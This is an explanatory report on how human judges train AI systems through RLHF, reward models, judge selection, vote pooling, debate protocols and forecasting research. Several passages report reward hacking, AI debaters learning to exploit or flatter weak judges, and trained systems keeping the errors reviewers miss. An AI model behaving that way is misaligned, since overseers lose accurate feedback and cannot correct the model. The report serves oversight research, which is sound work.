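# Improving human judgement for AI training: judge selection, review interfaces and the Delphi method

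## How human judgement trains AI systems, and how it goes wrong

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots train them partly on human judgements. A person reads two answers to the same request and says which is better, and many such judgements together steer the system towards the kind of answer people prefer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. According to the RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's textbook on the method, it emerged mainly as a way to handle problems that are hard to specify. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, for example, but people can often tell which of two answers is better. They also make mistakes, and a system trained on mistaken judgements learns the errors.

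In this report, a "judge" is anyone who assesses an AI system's output for use in training. Much of the literature uses "rater", "annotator" or "labeller" instead. Researchers have tried to improve judges' verdicts in three ways. First, they have selected judges carefully and trained them. Second, they have redesigned the review interface to direct judges to the parts of the output that decide the verdict, such as a doubtful claim or the first wrong step in a calculation. Third, they have combined several people's opinions through a structured procedure such as the Delphi method, in which panel members answer anonymously, see a summary of the panel's answers and revise their own.

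### From one verdict to a trained model

Lambert gives an example of a comparison in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF. In February 2025 he asked two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. In one poem the fish swims in circles in a small round bowl and promises to find new joys every day. The task is to choose the better poem. A judge in a real labelling project sees much the same screen, with a request, two outputs and a scale to click on. The outputs usually come from the family of models that the developer is training, because models differ in their habits and judgements of a less closely related model's answers are less useful.

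Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes an early interface at the AI company Anthropic with an eight-point scale, running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. For training, the developers reduced the eight points to two, A won or B won, which discarded how strongly the judge felt. The judge's reasons may never be recorded at all, a complaint that *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) makes about current methods in general. In that study, five computer science students ranked whole answers and also looked at the separate decisions behind an answer. One of them discovered that it mattered a great deal to avoid humanising the model, which the ranking task had not brought out. Five students are a tiny sample, but collecting rankings from more people would not recover the missing information.

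"Better" also means only better than the other answer shown. Both answers may be wrong, as Lambert points out, and the recorded verdict will look the same as if one were right.

The next step is to fit a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which answers judges would approve. It gives every answer a score r, and a standard formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

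P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a judge picks A is 50%. A one-point lead for A raises it to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. Verdicts that the model already rated as very likely change the scores little. A verdict to which it gave a 27% chance changes the scores almost three times as strongly as one to which it gave 73%. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would change nothing, and no particular score means "correct".

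After that, the judges are no longer involved. The system under training writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A judge's preference for one goldfish poem therefore influences the scores of thousands of texts that no judge will read. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, describes the whole sequence as an aggregation pipeline, from people's judgements to a learned objective to a model's behaviour.

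### Where people's verdicts enter in 2026

AI models now supply many of the comparisons, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown. In mathematics, a program can often check the answer, so no comparison is needed. Human comparisons remain expensive. Lambert's example of a smaller contract costs about half a million dollars and runs for six weeks, and he expects the buyer to throw out a good part of the early batches.

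People also shape training by writing the criteria for judging. Before labelling begins, the buyer and the labelling firm agree on long instructions that set priorities and settle difficult cases. When an automated grader replaces the judges, someone still has to decide what it should reward.

Someone then has to check the grader, and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) gives a good reason to. When a reward model was rewarded only for reaching the right verdict, it stopped verifying and relied on easier cues that earned a similar reward. Its verdicts still scored well, but its reasons drifted away from those people would give. Training on the reasons as well reversed the drift. *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (2026), a test of social understanding in AI assistants, also has people check rather than label. Each situation is built so that the right answer is known from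 the start, and people check whether the situations are realistic instead of labelling them one by one. This takes fewer human verdicts, but more depends on each one, so an error in any of them does more damage.

### Agreement, accuracy and the two kinds of error

The easiest check on judges is to give two of them the same items and count how often their verdicts match. This measures agreement, which people easily mistake for accuracy. Accuracy is how often a verdict matches an answer known independently of the judges.

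Suppose two judges compare the same 100 pairs of answers. Each picks answer A 70 times, and they agree on 80 pairs. That sounds good, but two people who picked A 70% of the time without reading a word would both say A on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the pairs and both say B on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. They would agree on 58% by luck. Kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the room above chance the judges have covered:

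kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0, so these two judges are about halfway.

Two judges who always pick the longer answer would agree on all 100 pairs. If the longer answer is A in 70 of them, chance agreement is again 58%, and the judges' kappa is 1.0. If the longer answer is the worse one in 40 pairs, both judges are wrong on those 40, and kappa does not reflect this. Two careful judges who are each right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent, would agree on only 82% of the pairs (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%). If A and B are the right answer equally often, the careful judges' kappa is 0.64, so a manager who chose judges by kappa would keep the less accurate two.

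The careful judges make random errors, which differ from person to person, so averaging their verdicts reduces the error. The other two share a systematic error, which remains however many verdicts one collects. Under the reward-model formula, if answer A is right and judges misread the pair at random 20% of the time, A's score settles about 1.4 points above B's, given enough verdicts. That lead is smaller than perfect judges would have produced, but the right answer still ranks first. If B is wrong but confidently written, and 70% of judges prefer it for its tone, B's score settles about 0.85 points above A's. Collecting ten times as many verdicts would only make that estimate more precise, and training against the score would teach the system to sound confident.

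Lambert lists several of these shared errors: judges prefer longer answers, give too much weight to an answer's opening words, and like answers that flatter them or echo their opinions. He thinks that length and formatting biases are easier to detect and correct than a bias towards flattery, which labelling instructions seldom mention. In a workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name context effects (an irrelevant third option changes the choice between two others), anchoring (a number seen earlier pulls an estimate towards it) and satisficing (people stop looking once something seems good enough). They add that researchers have rarely applied this literature to the evaluation of open-ended text, so how much these effects influence judges is mostly a guess.

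### What Irving and Askell asked about judges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell put the quality of judges on the research agenda and called for psychologists and other social scientists to join the field. They gave several reasons why people's answers go wrong. People have biases, and they may lack the relevant knowledge. For example, whether an injury amounts to malpractice can depend on both medicine and law. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, need more thought than anyone can give them. Irving and Askell wanted an AI system to learn the answer a person would give if they had their biases pointed out, all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time.

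Their main example was debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides which is right. The hope is that judges can follow arguments they could never have come up with themselves. But debaters might instead learn to exploit a weak judge's biases, and the two researchers suspected that debate does harm when judges fall below some threshold of ability. They did not know whether people are above or below that threshold, so they drew up a list of open questions, most of which apply to any method that learns from human judgements.

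"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" poses seven questions about how well people judge debates between AI systems. The first two are how skilled people are by default, without selection or training, and whether anyone can tell good judges from bad ones. One could compare a person's verdicts with those of other judges, of people who had more time, or of experts. Ideally, a method for selecting judges would work without an answer key, but testing the method requires one. The third question is whether judging skill carries over from one subject to another, which matters because the judges will eventually face arguments unlike any in the tests. The paper distinguishes this skill in weighing arguments from knowledge of the subject. The next two questions are whether practice, peer review or formal training makes people better judges, and whether groups do better than individuals, by majority vote,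 discussion or a structured procedure like Delphi. The last two are which kinds of question people answer well, and whether rules on how debaters may argue would make debates easier to judge.

The paper's optimism comes from forecasting tournaments, which had found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals did. Irving and Askell hoped that a similar programme could find, train or assemble "superjudges". They also thought the task was easier in one respect than ordinary social science, because a psychologist describing how people behave has to take them as they are. A developer who wants good verdicts can train the judges, or drop those who give poor data, provided that the filter does not introduce bias.

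Irving and Askell's informal trials suggest that the judge is not always the problem. In one, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson acting as judge, with one expert lying on purpose. The judge believed the liar because he or she had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert, who had little contact with the judge, never noticed. In a second debate, on a different question, the judge could ask questions throughout. Everyone who judged it picked the honest side, including those who only read the transcript. Irving and Askell caution that such trials are not real data, but the fix they report was a change in the procedure.

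### The UK AI Security Institute's version

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has since turned these questions into a research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, which opens with the problem of systematic human error. The agenda assumes that a model produces text, code or actions, and that each output has a quality someone could in theory establish, even if no one can see it straight away. It also assumes that the model has more knowledge about the task than either the judges or any AI assistants that help them. The problem is how to train the model towards good outputs under these conditions. Researchers call methods for doing this scalable oversight, meaning ways of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge reliably unaided.

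Most of the agenda's subproblems seem ready to be tested by experiment. One is whether it helps to give more weight to verdicts about which the judge is confident, or to judges whose confidence has proved accurate. Another is whether discussion before the verdict improves it. More time per item may improve each verdict but yields fewer of them, and the agenda includes the question of whether this trade-off is worthwhile. It also covers whether judges with an AI assistant ignore its advice or follow it uncritically. A separate strand deals with people who audit AI systems for rare bad behaviour, and who find it hard to stay alert because nearly everything they see is fine.

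Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), make the broader case. Irving is among the authors. They argue that human judgements matter at every stage of training, from the choice of data to the oversight of systems at work, and that researchers have examined the properties of those judgements remarkably little. They name five bottlenecks:

- judgements that are biased and shift with the context
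- values that differ from person to person and remain in dispute
- too little attention and time for everything that needs checking
- a weak grasp of what would have happened otherwise (counterfactual reasoning)
- checks that demand more expertise than the judge has

The three remedies address some of these problems better than others. Better judges might reduce bias and bring more expertise, and a better review interface might save attention. Contested values are a different kind of problem, because two judges who want different things from an AI system can disagree without either being wrong. The agenda on systematic error excludes this case by assuming that each output has a knowable quality. None of the three remedies obviously helps with counterfactual reasoning.

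### Why the kind of evidence matters

Better judges would help most on questions that have no answer key. Irving and Askell observed that a developer who had the key would train on it directly. Without one, nobody can measure accuracy, so it is tempting to measure agreement and hope that it reflects accuracy. Human approval is not a safe substitute either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which deals with using AI systems to do safety research, argues that approval does not indicate correctness on loosely defined tasks that are hard to supervise.

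Irving and Askell proposed starting with questions to which the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not, then moving to harder and more value-laden ones. Much of the research on judges uses questions of the first kind. An experiment with general-knowledge questions can measure accuracy exactly, but a judge who does well on them may do badly at reviewing a long piece of code. Records from a working labelling operation cover the real task, but often show only how far judges agreed. Theory can show which errors a procedure would remove if its assumptions held. Interviews and surveys can show how judges work, or at least how they say they work. So for any finding, one needs to know what the task was and whether anyone knew the right answer.

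Irving and Askell worried most about experiments that make a method appear to work when it does not. If the people standing in for AI debaters are poor liars, honesty will win because of a weakness that a trained system may not share. They had more confidence in comparisons between procedures. If one procedure reliably beats another in the laboratory, it may still do so with much more capable systems, even if neither keeps the accuracy it had in the laboratory.

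## Theory: which errors selection and pooling can remove

Choosing judges carefully helps only if some people make fewer errors than others, and pooling their verdicts helps only if different people make different errors. Neither method removes an error that everyone makes. A few simple formulas show how large the gains can be and what a developer needs to know about the judges before relying on those gains.

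### How much a screening test can gain

Suppose a developer tests a group of candidates and hires the top scorers. Compared with hiring at random, the expected gain in skill is

gain = r × i

The unit is the standard deviation of true skill, which measures how widely people's skill varies around the average. The correlation between test score and true skill, r, runs from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. The other term, i, is the difference between the average score of the people hired and the average score of all candidates, in standard deviations of the test. If scores follow a bell curve, i depends only on the fraction of candidates the developer hires: it is about 0.8 for the top half, 1.75 for the top tenth and 2.67 for the top hundredth. We multiply by r because chance and irrelevant abilities also affect scores, so candidates who score one standard deviation above average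 are, on average, only r standard deviations above average in skill.

With r = 0.3, hiring the top tenth of candidates raises average accuracy by 0.3 × 1.75 ≈ 0.53 standard deviations. If candidates are right 70% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the people hired will be right about 74% of the time. Hiring only the top hundredth adds only about two more points and takes ten times as many candidates per judge. Doubling r to 0.6 while still hiring the top tenth would add about four points. The developer would have to hire fewer than one candidate in a thousand to match that at r = 0.3.

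A value of 0.3 is not especially pessimistic. If the same candidates answer 20 test questions, luck alone will move a typical score by about 10 points, more than the 8 points that separate a typical candidate's true skill from the average. The correlation between the score and true skill on that kind of question is then about 0.62. With 100 questions it would be 0.87. But the developer wants judges for the real task, and if skill on the test questions has a correlation of 0.5 with skill on the task, the 20-question score has a correlation with skill on the task of only r = 0.62 × 0.5 = 0.31.

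The 0.62 was calculated, but the 0.5 was a guess. Measuring it would require knowing how often each judge is right on the real task, which nobody knows if the task has no answer key. Using experts' verdicts in place of an answer key gives only a correlation with the experts' opinions, including their mistakes. Credentials are no safer, since *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* mentions evidence that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

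Selection also works only if the candidates differ in the error it is meant to remove. If they all prefer the longer answer, no test can find an unbiased judge among them. If only some of them do, the test must include questions on which the longer answer is wrong, or the bias won't lower their scores.

### Majority votes and shared errors

The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for pooling in 1785. His jury theorem applies to judges who choose between two answers, err independently, and are each right with the same probability. If that probability is above one half, a majority of them is right more often than any one of them, and the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. With eleven judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 judges about 98%. If the probability is below one half, the majority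 is right less often than a single judge, and its accuracy falls toward zero as the panel grows. With eleven judges who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time.

The theorem applies to each question separately, so an average accuracy of 60% does not guarantee that pooling will help. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, where some feature of the answers misleads them. Each judge is right 60% of the time overall. A majority of eleven will be right on practically all of the easy questions and about 8% of the misleading ones, or about 54% overall. The panel does worse than a single judge, although its members are no less accurate on average than the judges in the first example.

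Ratings on a scale allow a more exact treatment. Let each judge's error have variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation), and let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' errors. The average of n ratings then has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average of n judges' ratings has variance ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. This is the sum of the n judges' own variances and the n(n − 1) shared terms, each of size ρσ², divided by n². As n grows, the second term of the formula shrinks towards zero and the first stays the same. Each judge's error can be treated as the sum of a part common to all judges and a part specific to that judge, with ρ as the common part's share of the variance. A shared error that raised every answer's rating equally would do no harm, since reward models use only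 the differences between scores. Shared errors matter when they favour some answers over others, for example when all the judges like confident prose.

Independent judges would have an error variance of σ²/n, so the formula also gives the number of independent judges that a panel is worth, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). It can never exceed 1/ρ:

| Judges on the panel | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.3 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 |
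|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Upper limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

When judges' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, a panel of any size is worth at most about 3.3 independent judges, and ten people already provide most of that. Five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are worth more than a hundred at 0.3. A developer with money for more verdicts would often do better to look for people who make different mistakes, such as those with different training or evidence.

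Selection can therefore make pooling less effective. A developer who keeps the candidates that agree best with the existing team will tend to hire people who share its errors, which raises ρ. Each new judge may score very well in selection yet add almost nothing to the panel's accuracy.

### Weighting judges by confidence or by estimated accuracy

A simple majority vote gives a guess the same weight as an answer the voter is sure of. *Optimally Interacting Minds* (Bahrami et al., 2010) studied what two people gain when they can tell each other how sure they are. Pairs of volunteers watched two brief displays, and each said which one contained a patch of higher contrast. When they disagreed, they talked and settled on a joint answer. The experimenters had set the contrast, so they knew which answer was right.

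In the model that best described the pairs, partners share their confidence, meaning the strength of what each saw divided by the noise in their own perception. If s₁ and s₂ are the two people's sensitivities to contrast, the model predicts a joint sensitivity of (s₁ + s₂)/√2. Two equally good observers should do about 1.4 times as well together as either would alone. If one partner's sensitivity is less than about 0.4 times the other's, the pair should do worse than the better partner alone, because the weaker partner's confidence gets too much weight.

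Confidence was also somewhat predictive of accuracy in a recent experiment closer to AI training. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited people online to read short debates between two copies of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy defended one of two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, and the researchers knew which statement was true. Judges chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Among judges who had read a debate on the claim, 61.3% of verdicts were right. Of the verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75, 74% were right. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75% and left just 27.6% of the verdicts. When the researchers combined individual verdicts into group decisions by majority vote, weighting the votes by confidence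 raised accuracy only slightly, from 62.5% to 65.3%.

Another approach estimates each judge's accuracy from the verdicts alone, ignoring what judges say about themselves. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979, with medical assessments in mind. It starts with the majority verdict on each item as the provisional answer. It then measures how often each judge departs from the provisional answers, recalculates those answers with more weight on the judges who departed least, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. For choices between two answers, a judge with accuracy p gets a weight of log(p/(1 − p)). One judge who is right 90% of the time therefore outweighs five who are right 60% of the time, which seems reasonable if their errors are independent.

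Both methods fail when most judges share an error. Suppose seven of ten judges always choose the longer answer, which is the worse one in 40% of the pairs, while the other three read carefully and are right 90% of the time. The majority always chooses the longer answer, and the Dawid-Skene calculation starts with the majority's choices as its provisional answers. The seven match these on every pair and the careful three on only 58%, so the method estimates the seven's accuracy at 100%, when it is actually 60%, and the careful three's at 58%, when it is actually 90%. Repeating the steps does not help, because the calculation assumes independent errors, and under that assumption seven people who always agree are much more likely to be right than to be making the same mistake every time.

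Weighting judges by confidence does no better when they are confident in their errors. Under the same logarithmic weights, seven judges who are wrong and 80% sure still outvote three who are right and 95% sure.

A developer who already knows where people tend to go wrong can also allow for those errors. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula for how well a judge's verdict is expected to match what the judge truly values. In a test where judges were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models put more weight on qualities such as factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods did. This adjustment can correct a shared error if the expectation comes from outside the verdicts, for instance from a study of when people fail to notice false claims. An expectation based on the verdicts themselves has the same problem as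 the seven judges.

### Why debate might help good judges and harm poor ones

Selection and pooling take each judge's reasoning as it is, whereas debate tries to change it and can amplify both its strengths and its flaws. Irving and Askell's threshold conjecture rests on a contrast between two imaginary judges. The first can check facts but does not know where to look, or has a bias but drops it once somebody points it out. An honest debater can help this judge a great deal. The second accepts evidence that supports existing beliefs and will not listen to an explanation of why it is misleading. A debater wins over this judge by supplying more misleading evidence, and training will teach debaters to do so.

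Irving and Askell call the threshold model "only intuition" and give two ways it could fail. The region between clear success and clear failure might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. If the threshold varies that much, a developer could certify a judge only for some class of questions, not for debate in general. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discussed the threshold six years later and still described experiments with human judges as a key need.

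Carro and colleagues have since supplied one. In the part of their study that asked people about the same claim before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. In a comparison condition, judges questioned a single AI adviser who argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and their accuracy hardly changed (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Debate helped these people on these topics, but they still chose the wrong statement more than 40% of the time. The conjecture is about debaters trained to exploit their judges, and nobody had trained these debaters to do that.

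The AI judges in the same study fit the idea of a threshold less neatly. Some were instructed to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, debate raised accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% for judges with the true belief and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% for those with the false one, as a threshold would predict. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, the misinformed judges improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. When given no belief, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 both started at about 85%. After debate, GPT-5.2 rose to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Judges with similar starting accuracy can apparently respond to debate in opposite ways, so testing what candidates already know would not show who benefits from it.

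A training experiment also gives reason to doubt a simple threshold. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used an AI model as judge, and tested a weakened version of it with different numbers of debate turns. Extra turns helped the weakened judge more than the standard one. When the first debater could reply to the second's criticism, training with the weakened judge led to nearly as high an accuracy as training with the standard judge and no reply. A longer debate can therefore partly make up for a weaker judge, so any threshold depends on the rules of the debate as well as on the judge.

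Whether a judge is good enough also depends on the system being overseen. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success in all four games fell as the overseen system grew stronger. A judge who is good enough today may therefore not be good enough for a later system.

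### Judges who are wrong in unknown places

AI training may not require judges who are always right. Mathematical work on debate usually treats the judge as an oracle, a device that answers any question put to it, and must then make an assumption about those answers. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) assumes that human verdicts reward correct answers reliably enough over the questions that judges actually receive. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) looks for an assumption that would still hold if judges had systematic blind spots. It supposes that judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones.

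He then adds a rule to the debate, in which one AI, Alice, argues that a statement is true and another, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace the judge's answers to them with any he likes. Alice can now win only with an argument that succeeds whichever questions Bob chooses. If judges are wrong on no more than ε of the questions, their errors can therefore do her argument no more damage than Bob could have done already, even if the errors are systematic and nobody knows where they are.

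The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving is less sure what happens with realistic ones. Bob would also have to mark every question anyone could ask, which is impractical. To avoid this, Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate. Whenever a question comes up, someone asks Cliff whether he would overrule the judge on it, then resets him so that he cannot adapt. Sampling ordinary questions shows whether Cliff overrules the judge on too many of them. But Cliff would have to plan his objections to the whole debate in advance, and Irving does not know how to remove that requirement.

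The rule also puts Alice at a large disadvantage. If there are a million possible questions and ε is 1%, Bob may overrule 10,000 of them. An argument about a specialised subject might rest on only 40 questions, and Bob can overrule every one. Wei Dai raised a version of this objection in the comments, using the example of whether a given computer program will ever stop. The answers relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs, so Bob could reject them all. Irving's reply does not address this. Alice would do best with a claim she can support in many unrelated ways, but it is unclear how many important claims are like that.

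Irving himself raises a more basic difficulty, which is that "a fraction of questions" could refer to either of two distributions. The natural distribution is the questions people normally get asked, and the induced distribution is the questions that reach the judge once debaters have trained to win. Suppose judges are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, and trained debaters steer the argument so that half of the questions they put to the judge fall within that 1%. The judge is then wrong half the time, even though the 1% figure was correct for ordinary questions. A developer can observe the induced distribution by watching trained debaters, whereas the natural one may be unknown. With either distribution, the developer is still assuming that the judges' error rate stays below ε.

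Wei Dai also asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving had wanted assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many important questions have no known answers to check judges against. Irving offered two replies. Sometimes the developer can pay for a better answer from a team with more expertise and more time, and the gap between its answers and an ordinary judge's gives some indication of ε. Otherwise the developer can raise ε until the rule starts to prevent useful work and then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this second option "isn't amazing". It bases ε on the rule's effect on useful work, and judges' real error rate could easily be higher. Comparison with the more expert team is sounder, although it misses any error that the team also makes.

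Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought that a single number was too crude. He wrote that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and that manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction while tiredness produces mostly random ones. Better working conditions or more verdicts would reduce the errors of tired judges, but more verdicts would not remove the errors caused by a debater who has learned to flatter, because every judge on the panel would be flattered.

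Later theory addresses the problem by banning fragile arguments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob either disputes one of these or shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. Suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject support it. If Alice says that 50 do, one mistaken paper would overturn her conclusion, so Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive. If she says that 66 do and the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least 17 of them, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by checking one of the 66 at random.

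Debate saves more checking when it continues into the smaller claims. If each claim is split into 99 smaller ones over three levels, a full check would cover about 970,000 claims. Bob's random choices have at least a 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, chance of catching a lie each time the debate runs, so a lie is very unlikely to survive a few hundred runs. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proves related results for a single AI system without an opponent, again for computations that tolerate a certain fraction of wrong answers from the oracle.

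Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, as they say all earlier theory has done. Doing substantially better would require a model of how people judge and when they go wrong, which their protocol does not include. Every debate still ends with a person ruling on a small claim, and Li and colleagues take that ruling as given.

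### What training does to the errors that remain

All of these calculations treat the judges' error rate as fixed, but training an AI system on their judgements changes it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that a system trained on human approval will keep the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

For example, suppose a system makes 100 errors, 80 easy to see and 20 hard. Reviewers catch 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 74 in all. If training removes exactly the kinds of error they caught, 8 easy errors and 18 hard ones remain. The same reviewers, working just as carefully, will now catch about 35% of what is left. After another round of training, they will catch about 14%. The system now makes 17 errors instead of 100, but nearly all of them are hard to see. By then, a screening test or a value of ε based on the original outputs would be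 far too optimistic. Researchers who trained models to win approval have measured effects of this kind directly.

The paper adds that AI systems may make mistakes that no human colleague would. In its example, a research agent writes a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer experienced with human errors may not think to check the file name. AI systems also produce a large volume of work, which pressures reviewers to read faster.

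Shared error is also a problem when combining many studies. The paper imagines ten studies that each suggest that a new system is safe. Together they would be strong evidence if they were independent, but they are worth little more than one study if all ten rest on the same mistaken theory of how such systems behave. Reviewers who share a bias make the studies still more dependent on one another. Some sources of dependence, such as a common technique, are easy to find, but the paper warns that groups of studies can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. Checking pairs of judges or studies for correlation would not reveal this.

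The paper briefly discusses three direct remedies (better judges, better interfaces and structured deliberation) and describes them as "likely to be insufficient, as human judgement is fundamentally limited". This claim is about how far judgement can eventually improve. The paper does not estimate how much any of the remedies would improve judgement before reaching that limit, which a developer who has to train a system this year would want to know.

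The paper favours breaking hard tasks into parts that people can judge more easily, by debate or a similar method, but accepts that some parts will still need judgement. For example, experts may disagree about how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a different system. Existing methods assume that one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each part, and they lack a good way to combine verdicts whose uncertainties are correlated. Breaking up a task helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, and the paper leaves open how often this is true in safety research. It recommends testing different forms of support for judges on tasks that experts find easy and non-experts find hard, so that the experts' answers can be used to check the judges' verdicts.

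## Experiments on choosing and training judges

The best evidence that one can identify people with good judgement, and improve their judgement by training, comes from forecasting. Between 2011 and 2013 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. The Good Judgment Project, run by the psychologists Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues, did best in both years. It also used the tournament for experiments, randomly assigning its volunteers to different kinds of training and ways of working together.

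*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes such tournaments as competitions on a level playing field that show which people, teams or algorithms are more accurate, and on which topics. Forecasters gave probabilities for questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. They could change their forecasts as often as they liked until the question closed, and they later learned the outcome.

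### How the Brier score works

The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for any other. Suppose a forecaster says that an event is 75% likely. If it happens, the score is

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

If the event does not happen, the score is 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125. A perfect forecaster scores 0, the worst possible score is 2, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5 on every question with two outcomes.

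The score also gives people a reason to report what they really believe. If a forecaster thinks an event has probability p but reports q, the score they should expect is

2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when q equals p. Someone who is 70% sure and says so can expect a score of 0.42. If they claim to be 95% sure, they can expect about 0.55.

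Two abilities lower the score. One is calibration, which means, for example, that events a forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The other is resolution, which means giving high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. Calibration alone is of little use, because a judge of AI outputs who gave the first answer in every pair a 50% chance of being better could be perfectly calibrated without telling the developer anything about which answer is better.

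### Training, teams and elite teams

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine conditions in the first year of the experiments reported in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. Each condition combined one of three training options with one of three ways of working. Another 653 people traded in prediction markets. The training options were no training, scenario training and probability training. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures and use decision trees. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and beware of overconfidence. Each training module took about 45 minutes. Some people worked alone, some also worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts, and some worked in teams of up to 25 that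 shared information and argued on a website.

In the second year the researchers dropped scenario training and the middle arrangement, and limited teams to 15 people. They also took the 60 best performers of the first year, about the top 2%, and put them into five elite teams of 12. They called these people superforecasters. The second year's average Brier scores, for questions that stayed open for at least a month, were:

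| How people worked | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Elite teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, training alone lowered the Brier score by about 8%, teamwork alone by about 18%, and the two together by 28%. The elite teams' Brier score was about a third lower than that of the trained ordinary teams. On questions with two outcomes, a forecaster would score 0.39 by always giving a probability of 56% to the outcome that happened, 0.28 by always giving it 63%, and 0.19 by always giving it 69%.

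The training effect is small, but it came from 45 minutes of instruction and lasted through a forecasting season of eight or nine months. It was statistically clear in both years overall. The second-year comparison probably understates the effect, because some people in the untrained group had taken scenario training the year before.

Teamwork had a larger effect, but team members were also coached to hold each other to high standards of evidence and to criticise constructively, so the experiment measures the combined effect of teams and coaching. The benefit remained when the researchers allowed for how early people first answered and how often they revised. Merely seeing other people's forecasts helped less. In the middle weeks of the first year, it improved the score from 0.40 to 0.39 for untrained people and from 0.36 to 0.34 for those with probability training, while untrained teams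 reached 0.33 and trained teams 0.30. People who share news and arguments will also share some errors, which matters if a developer plans to average their verdicts afterwards.
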